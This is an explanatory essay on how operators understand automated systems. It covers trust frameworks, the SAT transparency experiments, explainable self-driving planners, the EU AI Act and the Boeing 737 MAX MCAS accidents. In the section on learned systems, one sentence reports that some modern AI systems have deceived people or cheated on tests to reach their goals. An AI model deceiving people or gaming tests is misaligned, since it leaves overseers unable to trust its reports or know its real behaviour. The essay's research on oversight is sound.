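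Lyons himself invites some confusion by writing of a robot's "intent" and comparing knowledge of its rules of conduct to an understanding of a person's moral structure. In *Explainable artificial agents*, Papagni (2022) recounts the philosopher John Searle's objection to Dennett that treating a machine as if it had mental states is different from believing that it has them. The difference matters when an operator expects more than the design provides. For example, an officer who believed the system cared about human life might expect it to help the lifeboat. Papagni considers it ethical to attribute intentions to machines as long as the machines are obviously artificial. He wants machines' explanations to help users choose the way of thinking that suits each situation.

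### Knowing the purpose alone

People can use most everyday devices knowing little more than what they are for, without knowing how they work. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy gives an example he credits to Dennett. A traveller sets the alarm clock in a motel room and it wakes him, though he has never paid attention to its mechanism.

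Knowing what the alarm clock is for stops being enough on the night of a storm, when the power may fail. A traveller who knows that the clock runs on mains electricity will set a second alarm, but one who doesn't may oversleep. As with the ground sensors, he knows about the storm but can't connect it to the device. Knowing a system's purpose is enough as long as nothing interferes with how it works, but supervisors, unlike motel guests, are there mainly for the times when something does.

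People also seem to prefer explanations that refer to purpose. Participants in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) judged explanations of what cars had done in 14 driving scenarios. A *teleological* explanation gives the purpose of an action, such as slowing to let a cyclist pass. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as the car keeping its speed if the road had been clear. Participants rated teleological explanations significantly higher in quality. How much an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose best predicted how good and how trustworthy participants found it. It made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving.

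These ratings measure what people find satisfying, not what helps them catch an error. The officer who knows only the system's purpose could be satisfied with "the ship is turning to avoid a vessel" even when no vessel is there.

### Purpose, process and performance as grounds for trust

A similar division appears in research on trust. John Lee and Katrina See wrote in 2004 that trust in automation rests on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as intended.

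Purpose corresponds roughly to Lyons's intentional model and process to his analytical model. Performance has no exact counterpart, although his task model includes information on reliability. However, Lee and See were describing what people base their trust on, which can be a mistaken belief. An officer might trust the collision-avoidance system because she thinks it checks every echo against a camera, when the ship has no camera.

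Lee and See also noted that people infer one basis of trust from another. After watching a hundred sound turns, the officer may conclude that the method behind them is sound too. The inference is reasonable, but the method may still have a flaw that none of those hundred encounters exposed. In the research Lee and See reviewed, trust that rested on a single basis was more fragile than trust that rested on several.

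Researchers have measured the three bases separately, at least as attitudes. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, reanalysed answers to two trust questionnaires from earlier experiments. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether answers to a set of questions all vary together, as they would if the questions measured one thing, or fall into separate groups. Performance, process and purpose came out as distinct factors in a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to fit Lee and See's scheme. The other questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, separated trust from distrust and was only weakly related to the first, although both are meant to measure trust in automation.

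The result makes it more plausible that people think about a system's purpose and process separately, but it does not show that they know about them separately, because someone can report confidence in a process she has misunderstood. To test Lyons's distinction directly, researchers would need something like the two briefings on the ship. They would teach some operators only the purpose, others only the method and others both, then see whether each group missed the failures the framework predicts. Carney and colleagues partly tested the distinction by scoring functions and limits separately, but a driver can learn a limit, such as trouble with motorcycles, without knowing what causes it.

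### Tool or teammate

The officer may also have an idea of what kind of thing the system is. According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), this idea determines what kind of conflict arises when a person and an AI system disagree. Someone who sees the system as an advanced tool will treat the disagreement as technical and look at the data and the algorithm. If she sees it as a humanlike teammate, she may interpret the same disagreement in terms of motives and roles, and think the system is being unsupportive or taking over her job.

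Matthews and colleagues use the *Brunswik lens model* to analyse technical disagreements. It represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Suppose the officer and the system are both judging whether an echo is a real vessel. The cues *x* might be the echo's strength, its steadiness from one radar sweep to the next, and whether there is a matching radio broadcast. The weights *w* represent how much each cue counts, so knowing the system's three weights would give the officer an analytical model of it. If the system relies almost entirely on strength and the officer on the missing broadcast, comparing their weights shows where they differ. Records of past echoes could then show how well each cue predicts a vessel, and so whose weights are better.

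In their own research, Matthews and colleagues asked people to judge whether a human figure was a security threat, using cues they could see and cues that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. People weighted the cues fairly rationally but gave too little weight to some of the reported ones. For example, they gave less weight to signs of aggression that the partner reported than to those they saw themselves.

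There is less evidence for the two pictures themselves. In one questionnaire, people read 20 descriptions of a robot assessing a possible threat. In half of them the robot used physical measurements such as chemical traces, and in the other half it judged psychological signs such as an aggressive posture. Trust in the two kinds of judgement formed two distinct but correlated factors. This fits the theory, but the descriptions varied the robot's task, not what people thought the robot was. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, partly because humanlike conflicts with AI systems are still new.

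Their distinction does not replace Lyons's. An officer may regard the system as a tool without knowing how it classes encounters, or regard it as a colleague and know this in detail. But how she sees the system could still affect which questions she asks. When the ship ignores her order, she might check the system's rules if she thinks of it as a tool, or wonder why it isn't listening to her if she thinks of it as a teammate.

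### What an operator can know about a learned system

The engineers in the ship example could tell the officer where head-on ends and crossing begins because a person had chosen that boundary. When a system learns the boundary from examples, nobody has chosen it, and the engineers may not be able to say where it lies.

Liao and Vaughan distinguish a *functional* understanding of what a model can do from a *mechanistic* understanding of how it works. In 2023, they reported that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind a large language model's output. Some methods that had looked promising could mislead, and many models were proprietary, so outsiders could not examine their inner workings. Three years later, Matthews and colleagues still describe machine-learning algorithms as opaque, and think that a user who watches one run gains little except extra workload. Researchers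 have therefore turned to *explainability*, in which the system gives a reason for its output.

That reason may not describe the computation that produced the output. Papagni treats all explanations as incomplete approximations of the actual decision process. He also draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's idea that people making sense of events look for plausible stories more than accurate ones. An operator who accepts a plausible but inaccurate reason has a false analytical model and no obvious cause to doubt it. Matthews and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a robot more when they could hear it talk through a dilemma in "inner speech". The added trust would be misplaced if the speech did not match the computation.

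Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tried to tie the stated reason to the decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, preprint 2024; published in *Nature*, September 2026) describes their method, CW-Net. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of the network that plans the car's path. The module translates the network's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", which it learned from 130 million labelled examples. The last part of the network has to use those concepts to choose the path, and the car displays the same concepts to the driver.

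On a private track, a test car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. The explanations showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account and had chosen a path that would have hit him. The car stopped only because a separate emergency-braking procedure took over when the car got too close.

The driver knew that the car stopped to avoid a collision, but he was wrong about what made it stop. Every stop he watched would have reinforced his mistake. Once he knew the real cause, he could slow down or take over earlier near cyclists instead of relying on a last-resort safeguard.

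In larger online studies, people watched simulations of real situations from Las Vegas, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. These results are weaker evidence that people understood the car's reasons, because the safety driver could have predicted the stops before he saw any explanation.

The link between explanation and decision also has limits. The driver learns which concepts went into the choice of path, but not what in the camera image made the module report "close to cyclist", and the module can only report concepts that the researchers trained it to recognize. The researchers trained the module to imitate the original planner's driving, so its explanations describe the modified planner, not the original. Still, this design gives a much stronger guarantee that the explanation reflects the decision than having a separate program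 write one afterwards.

An operator whose system has no such module can still have a partial analytical model. The operator of Lyons's rescue robot, for example, needed to know only that the ground sensors were among its inputs. Engineers can list a system's inputs even when they cannot explain its internal workings, and they can test the system and tell the operator where it fails. If a learned network classified the encounters at sea, the officer could know that it uses radar and radio broadcasts, and that in trials it misjudged small fishing boats in heavy rain. But she would have no rule for predicting how it would classify the next vessel.

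Learning can make the intentional model less dependable too. Lyons assumed that a system's purpose is whatever its designers had in mind, which is usually close to the truth for a system with hand-written rules. Matthews and colleagues point to modern AI systems that have deceived people or cheated on tests to reach their goals. The operator's manual for such a system can correctly state what the designers wanted while the system does something else.

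## The case for showing operators the automation's reasoning

Engineers can teach the officer in advance that a radar echo alone can make her ship turn, but she cannot learn from that training whether an echo caused the turn she is watching now. Supporters of transparency want the screen to show the operator the reason for a decision when she has to judge it. The most developed version of this view comes from Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who study how one person can supervise several uncrewed vehicles.

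### Why seeing the reasons should help

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) starts from earlier studies in which operators doubted an automated system because they could not tell what state it was in or why it had acted. Such doubt can lead operators to reject the automation when it is right, which is called *disuse*. The opposite error, *misuse*, is accepting it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute both errors to trust that does not match the system's reliability.

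Proponents of transparency want operators to have *calibrated trust*, which is high when the system is reliable and low when it is not. They are not trying to raise trust overall. They write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because someone who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. An operator with calibrated trust should use the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

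Visible reasoning also lets the operator contribute what she knows. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the same research, describes an agent (the group's word for an automated system that pursues goals with some independence) that has planned around constraints x, y and z. An operator who has read intelligence reports that the agent lacks may know that z no longer matters, and can tell it to plan around only x and y. Without the explanation, she "may not realise that the agent's planning is suboptimal". Lyons had made a similar point with his rescue robot and its compromised ground sensors.

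Adella Bhaskara reviewed the early experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, spelled out the assumption behind them. Information about a system's intentions, reasoning and plans gives the operator an accurate mental model, which leads to calibrated trust, more appropriate reliance and better performance. The argument contains at least three claims that researchers can test separately:

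| Claim | A test | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the reasoning corrects the operator's mental model | Compare the beliefs of operators who have worked with and without the display | Both groups hold the same false beliefs |
| A better mental model lets her predict the system's errors | Describe new situations and ask where the system will go wrong | Operators with accurate beliefs foresee no more errors than the others |
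| Predicting errors leads to well-placed reliance | Record which plans she accepts and rejects | She expects a plan to fail and accepts it anyway, perhaps because she is too busy to make another |

Better decisions alone would not confirm all three, because a display can help an operator judge one plan without teaching her anything lasting. That help would still be useful, but she would lose it whenever the display was unavailable.

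### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues set out what a display should contain in their *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model. They based its three levels on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. They also drew on Lee and See's purpose, process and performance, and on a computer science framework that describes a software agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions.

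Suppose an operator defending a coastal base has to send one of two drones to identify an unknown boat. Drone 1 is closer, but the planning system recommends Drone 2. This example is invented, though most of its display features come from the 2014 report.

| Level | What the display should convey | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | A map with both drones and their fuel, the goal "identify boat", and a dashed line from Drone 2 to the boat |
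| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account | A no-fly zone between Drone 1 and the boat, and a larger icon for Drone 2 because it will arrive sooner |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, their likelihood, and its uncertainty about them | Arrival in six minutes for Drone 2 and nine for Drone 1, with a wide band around each route because the wind report is old |

With only Level 1, the operator can't see why the system didn't choose Drone 1, which is closer. She might overrule it and send Drone 1, which would have to detour around the no-fly zone. At Level 2, she sees that the zone explains the choice. If she has just heard that the zone has been lifted, she also knows that the plan is out of date and Drone 1 could fly straight to the boat.

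Level 2 overlaps with Lyons's analytical model, which, in Bhaskara's summary, includes the rationale for a system's recommendations and an understanding of its programming. The no-fly zone on the screen gives the rationale for this recommendation, while training could teach the operator the general rule that the system avoids such zones.

In Endsley's account of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat the levels in their own model as different kinds of information, which an operator may not always need together. They suggest that an operator short of time might manage with only the proposed action and its expected outcome, Levels 1 and 3. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this. In the drone example, this information would work well while the no-fly zone was in force, since the operator could see that Drone 2 would arrive first. After the zone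 had lapsed, she could not see that the nine minutes predicted for Drone 1 depended on the zone.

Chen and colleagues expected a fuller display to increase workload, and proposed offsetting some of the increase by having the system do difficult calculations, such as estimating the chance of success. They also favoured *ecological interface design*, which represents abstract quantities through features people can see at a glance, such as size, colour or thickness. The larger icon for Drone 2, for instance, saves the operator from comparing two arrival times.

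### The experiments on planning for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest numerical support for the SAT model. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles from a computer. Before each mission, they monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. A planning system then recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice.

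Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed the plans without reasons. Another added the reasoning as text and as a wheel of wedges whose size and colour represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed which information was uncertain, using transparent wedges and vehicle icons, and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

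Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions with each display. The system made these errors because it had not taken account of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. Bhaskara gives the participants' success rates with the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one. The remaining figures in this table follow from those by arithmetic:

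| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

A participant who always accepted Plan A, the system's recommendation, would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants with the simplest display did only slightly better. Showing the system's reasons improved decisions both when the recommendation was right and when it was wrong. Also showing its uncertainty helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Participants did not reject more of the good plans, so the uncertainty information did not just make them more suspicious.

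Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time as the displays became more transparent. Earlier research had found such increases. For example, Helldin and colleagues found in a 2014 study that showing people the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped them classify targets but slowed them down and added to their workload.

The experiment was unusually favorable to transparency, because participants had information that the system had not taken into account and could compare the reasons on the screen with messages they had recently read. The information behind the recommendations was also always accurate. On the ship, by contrast, a false echo would produce a false reason, and the display would label a nonexistent vessel "head-on".

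Participants also trusted the system's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest. Plan A was wrong just as often with every display, so this rise in trust is not in itself a success by Chen and colleagues' standard. The 2018 paper on the SAT model suggests that trust rises because people who see a system display its uncertainty come to trust its ability to recognise its own limits. That kind of trust would be sensible, but a general rise in trust ratings does not show that participants had it.

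*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment in which participants defended a base with several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. One display showed a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, a second added the system's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in the system's plans. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better with the more transparent displays, without reporting significantly more workload.

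Unlike the participants in the 2016 experiment, they also took longer to respond, probably because they had more information to process. Stowers and colleagues considered the delay a minor drawback. It would be minor for the ship's officer, who has a few minutes, but perhaps not for someone with only seconds to act.

Both experiments support the claim that a fuller display leads to better decisions, but they provide much less evidence about how it does so. Bhaskara pointed out that none of the five early studies she reviewed, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, had tested whether transparency improved operators' mental models. Participants could have made better choices by checking each plan's reasons against the intelligence messages, without learning to predict the system's errors.

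### When uncertainty information helps

Supporters of the SAT model have good reason to want displays to show uncertainty, since operators need to know when to examine a recommendation more closely. But the benefit that Mercado and colleagues found did not appear in every case.

Selkowitz and colleagues tested displays for a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state best when the display included its expected outcomes. Bhaskara reports that adding the robot's uncertainty did not improve results further. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies of displays based on the SAT model. Trust rose as the displays became more transparent, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

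*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which extra detail even did harm. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from a system that recommended route changes. Those who saw the reason for a change, such as dense fog on the current route, accepted fewer bad recommendations. Those who were also told how old the report was lost most of that advantage.

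This last detail left participants unsure what to make of the recommendation, though it was not itself a statement of uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues had told people what was uncertain and what it might affect, while the convoy's supervisors had to work out whether fog reported an hour ago would still be there. That may explain why the added information helped in Mercado's study but not in the convoy study, although the tasks also differed in other ways. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the current one, and the system's reasons then made little difference to how readily participants accepted bad recommendations.

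How a display presents uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues warned that numerical probabilities confuse people. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it looks like a fivefold improvement when expressed as a change in odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommended ranges and graphics where possible, and thought users would need special training to interpret predictions and their uncertainty, especially when the values were extreme.

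### Different contents under the same level

The SAT model gives designers a common vocabulary, but they do not use it consistently. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put content from one level at another, or repeated it at several, even within a single display. Displays from the laboratory that developed the model also differed from one another. Two experiments on "Level 2" may therefore test different interpretations of that level.

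For example, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the Level 1 display for the supply-carrying robot included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and that the next version added the main "motivator" behind its actions and plans as Level 2 information. It is hard to see why the first counts as basic information and the second as reasoning. Some of this confusion comes from the 2014 report, which lists the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3.

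The most detailed displays differed even more. Besides the automation's reasoning, they showed uncertainty in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, predicted outcomes in the one by Selkowitz and colleagues, and the age of a report in the convoy study. If "high transparency" helps in one experiment and not in another, the results may not conflict, because the participants saw different information. Each display also usually contained everything in the simpler ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of adding a particular kind of information from the effect of putting more on the screen.

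Skraaning and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was too early to treat the SAT model as a validated basis for design. They thought the evidence for better task performance and trust was stronger than the evidence on workload or situation awareness, but still inconsistent.

A supporter could reply that the SAT model lists the kinds of information an operator may need and does not imply that each added level should bring a fixed gain. All five studies in Bhaskara's review included a display that showed the system's reasoning, in forms as varied as written explanations, icons and bar graphs. In three of them, participants did better on at least one measure with the reasoning than with only basic information. If reasoning helps in several forms and tasks, the benefit probably does not depend on how one designer interprets Level 2.

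This is a fair defence of the general claim that reasons help, which later experiments on advice and pooled analyses have examined further. But designers can't use it to decide which reasons to show, or whether to show uncertainty with them. To find that out, researchers would have to compare specific information, such as the no-fly zone and the age of the wind report, and describe exactly what participants saw.

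### The view in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this view a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

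These duties are all based on the assumption that people need to understand a system to oversee it properly, but neither article requires a display like the one in the drone example. A provider might meet some of the requirements through written instructions or by recommending training, and the articles do not specify how much of the system's reasoning an operator should see while working.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

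The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it excludes the kind of vehicle team that Chen's group studied. It also leaves aircraft, cars and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws, although EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The officer's collision-avoidance system would probably fall under one of those laws.

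## The case for showing operators less

Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could check the system's reasons against information it lacked. But a driver whose car starts to slide on a wet bend knows little about the skid that the car's sensors don't measure better, and she may have only a second before the car leaves the road. An explanation would come too late to use and might draw her eyes to the dashboard.

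*Electronic stability control* corrects skids without the driver's approval. If the rear wheels lose their grip and the car begins to spin, or the front wheels lose their grip and the car ploughs straight on, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, made the system compulsory on new cars and light trucks through *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). In a later notice, NHTSA reported that the system reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks and vans.

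Stability control is the standard example of seeing-through transparency, which means automation designed to go unnoticed. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason for it to show drivers what it is doing. The crash figures are good evidence that the system works, but not that hiding it helps, because NHTSA did not compare a hidden version with one that displayed its actions to drivers.

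### The cost of an explanation

The argument for hiding automation starts from the operator's limited attention. If an aircraft had 50 automatic functions and a pilot needed two seconds to read what each one was doing, checking them all once would take 100 seconds, during which the pilot would not be looking at anything else. Skraaning and colleagues think that a radical seeing-into approach to advanced automation "will almost certainly result in information overload". They cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator in which transparency distracted operators from their main tasks.

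The second argument is that people install automation to save effort. Engineers are developing systems for nuclear plants that diagnose faults and recommend actions, partly to reduce the crew's workload. If the crew has to follow the reasoning behind every diagnosis, that work may be as demanding as the work the system took over. The system would also have to slow down to their pace, as Bainbridge pointed out.

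An indicator can also prompt people to act when they should not. A driver who sees a light flash during a skid might take it for a fault and brake hard. If the system is handling the skid better than she could, her best response is to keep steering where she wants to go, which she can do without the light.

Supporters of transparency can reply that a good display does not show everything all the time. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (2024), a review of 14 empirical papers, found mixed results and a shift in emphasis from constant high transparency towards displays that adapt to the situation. Adaptive displays answer part of the objection about overload, but designers still have to decide when to show each function, and there may be some they should never show.

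### Three boxes and three depths of comprehension

Skraaning and colleagues sort designs by how much of the automation's workings the operator can see, and describe three levels at which the operator might understand them. The last column applies their scheme to the ship's collision-avoidance system.

| Design | What the operator understands | What the ship's officer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Glass box | *Full comprehension*: how the automation works inside, in depth | The radar echo, the type of encounter, and the rule that led to the turn |
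| Translucent box | *Attainable comprehension*: a simplified rationale for decisions that are otherwise opaque | "Turning to starboard for the vessel ahead" |
| Black box | *Minimal comprehension*: the automation seems invisible | The ship changes course, with no message |

The SAT model and Lyons's framework are both examples of the glass box. An example of the black box is the fly-by-wire aircraft. Its computers turn the pilot's movements of the controls into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, but the pilot feels that he is flying the aircraft directly.

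The idea of a translucent box came from research on explainable AI, where developers often build an opaque system first and explain its outputs afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues had found no method for designing such a box, and suggested borrowing from relationships such as those between rider and horse or hunter and dog. A rider may know what frightens a horse without being able to say how it chooses its footing.

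Attainable comprehension is a modest and sensible goal for a learned system that nobody fully understands. But it is also meant to build trust in the system, which may not deserve it. Skraaning and colleagues include the risks of telling operators only what they need to know in their list of open questions.

The term "black box" covers two different kinds of system. Engineers fully understand a fly-by-wire controller and hide its workings because they consider it robust, whereas a deep neural network is opaque because nobody can fully explain it. The argument from stability control supports hiding only the first kind, since engineers need to know how a system can fail before they can say that its user need not worry about it.

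Skraaning and colleagues point out that a glass box might let an operator watch the automation without giving her any way to control it.

### What MCAS did

The main counterexample to the case for hidden automation is the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) describes the software and its faults in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

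Boeing developed the MAX from the earlier 737 NG, with larger engines mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold.

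When everything worked, a pilot pulling back in a steep turn would notice only that the column felt heavier, as it would have on the older aircraft. In that respect MCAS resembled stability control.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot could counter the movement with a thumb switch on the control column. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still too high, it would push the nose down again five seconds later.

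Each push moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. Several pushes could therefore tilt it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

### How MCAS disappeared from view

Boeing's designers at first considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but not one to show that it was active. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing later treated MCAS as part of the *speed trim system*, which also moves the stabiliser automatically, and merged the MCAS warning with that system's failure light. Emails between the developers and the FAA show that Boeing also wanted MCAS removed from the flight crew's manual and training material, and the FAA agreed.

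Some designers may have worried about giving pilots too many indications, but Skraaning and colleagues found little documentation of this. The evidence for a commercial motive is better. According to Boeing's meeting minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In its final report on the 737 MAX, the US House Transportation Committee identified Level B training, which needs no flight simulator, as a design objective. The aircraft would be cheaper for airlines to adopt if their 737 pilots needed little retraining.

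This shows that a company can gain from hiding a function even when pilots do not benefit, but it does not refute the argument from attention.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. Someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct what the pilots experienced.

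The trouble began before MCAS could operate. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of an imminent stall, started and did not stop. Alerts soon showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the left and right sides of the aircraft differed, and the crew had to work out which side was correct. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer had trouble finding. They also raised the flaps, a normal step after take-off, without knowing that this armed MCAS.

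When MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain lowered the flaps slightly and used the thumb switch to bring the nose back up. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down, but the crew raised them again. The captain kept countering MCAS without telling the first officer. After 21 pushes he handed over the controls, perhaps to prepare for landing or look for the fault. The first officer did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

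The pilots' knowledge of the older 737 could also have misled them. When the autopilot tilts the stabiliser the wrong way, pulling back on the column trips a switch that stops the movement. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so it disabled that switch. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not a faulty MCAS, and a pilot could not tell which was moving the stabiliser. Barshi and colleagues describe the result as a system that was completely predictable to its designers but seemed unpredictable to the pilot.

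A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely. Soon after the crash, the FAA concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about MCAS, but one flight was weak evidence for that conclusion.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within three seconds. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees, nearly a full push, in eight.

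Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a mixture of design and certification shortcomings, maintenance problems and pilot errors, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). In the passages of their report that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, they note that the earlier crew's log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the checklist that crew had used. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew had that information.

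After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, according to Barshi and colleagues, but their aircraft crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the accident to repeated nose-down commands that MCAS gave because of false sensor data (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US National Transportation Safety Board disputed parts of their report and said in a news release that they had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023).

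The Lion Air crash killed 189 people and the Ethiopian crash 157, a total of 346 in the FAA's figures. Skraaning and colleagues give 364, apparently because two digits were transposed.

### What regulators required before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020. Its review led to changes in the software, the alerts and what pilots had to know:

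| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | It could push again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch | It can push only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
| Strength | Repeated pushes could overpower the control column | It stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
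| Alert that the sensors disagree | It worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | It works on every MAX |
| Pilots' knowledge | The manual and the training for the new model left MCAS out | Training covers MCAS, and the flight manual has eight new or revised procedures |

US airline pilots had to complete special ground and flight training before flying the MAX. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser now covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement. Pilots had found the old checklist harder to match to MCAS, if they thought of it at all, because MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently. Airlines also had to test both sensors on every aircraft.

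The FAA based these changes on the principle that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. In normal operation, MCAS is almost as unobtrusive as before and gives no new signal. If the two sensors disagree and MCAS shuts down, a light marked SPEED TRIM FAIL comes on, but the crew does not need to do anything.

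Critics still thought the FAA relied too much on the crew. One objected that better procedures and training were replacing design changes that would meet the latest rules on alerts. This critic's comments appear in a copy of the FAA's findings on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

### What the 737 MAX case proves

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022) presents the accidents as a catastrophic failure of transparency. The Lion Air pilots were working against a system nobody had told them about, and they had no display that could have revealed it.

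Someone who favours hidden automation can answer that the fault lay in MCAS itself. Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether MCAS could have been hidden safely with several sensors, more reliable maintenance and a cockpit that did not overload the pilots. They call the case "a cautionary one; not a refutation" of the seeing-through approach.

The Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes give some support to this answer. The Lion Air crew was already dealing with a shaking control column and several alerts, and one more message could have added to the confusion. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS, but that did not save them. However, neither crew had a display that showed when MCAS was moving the stabiliser, and a pilot who knows that the system exists may still not know when it is acting. A clear message naming MCAS might have helped more than all the other alerts together, but nobody can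 tell from these accidents because no crew faced the same failure with such a message.

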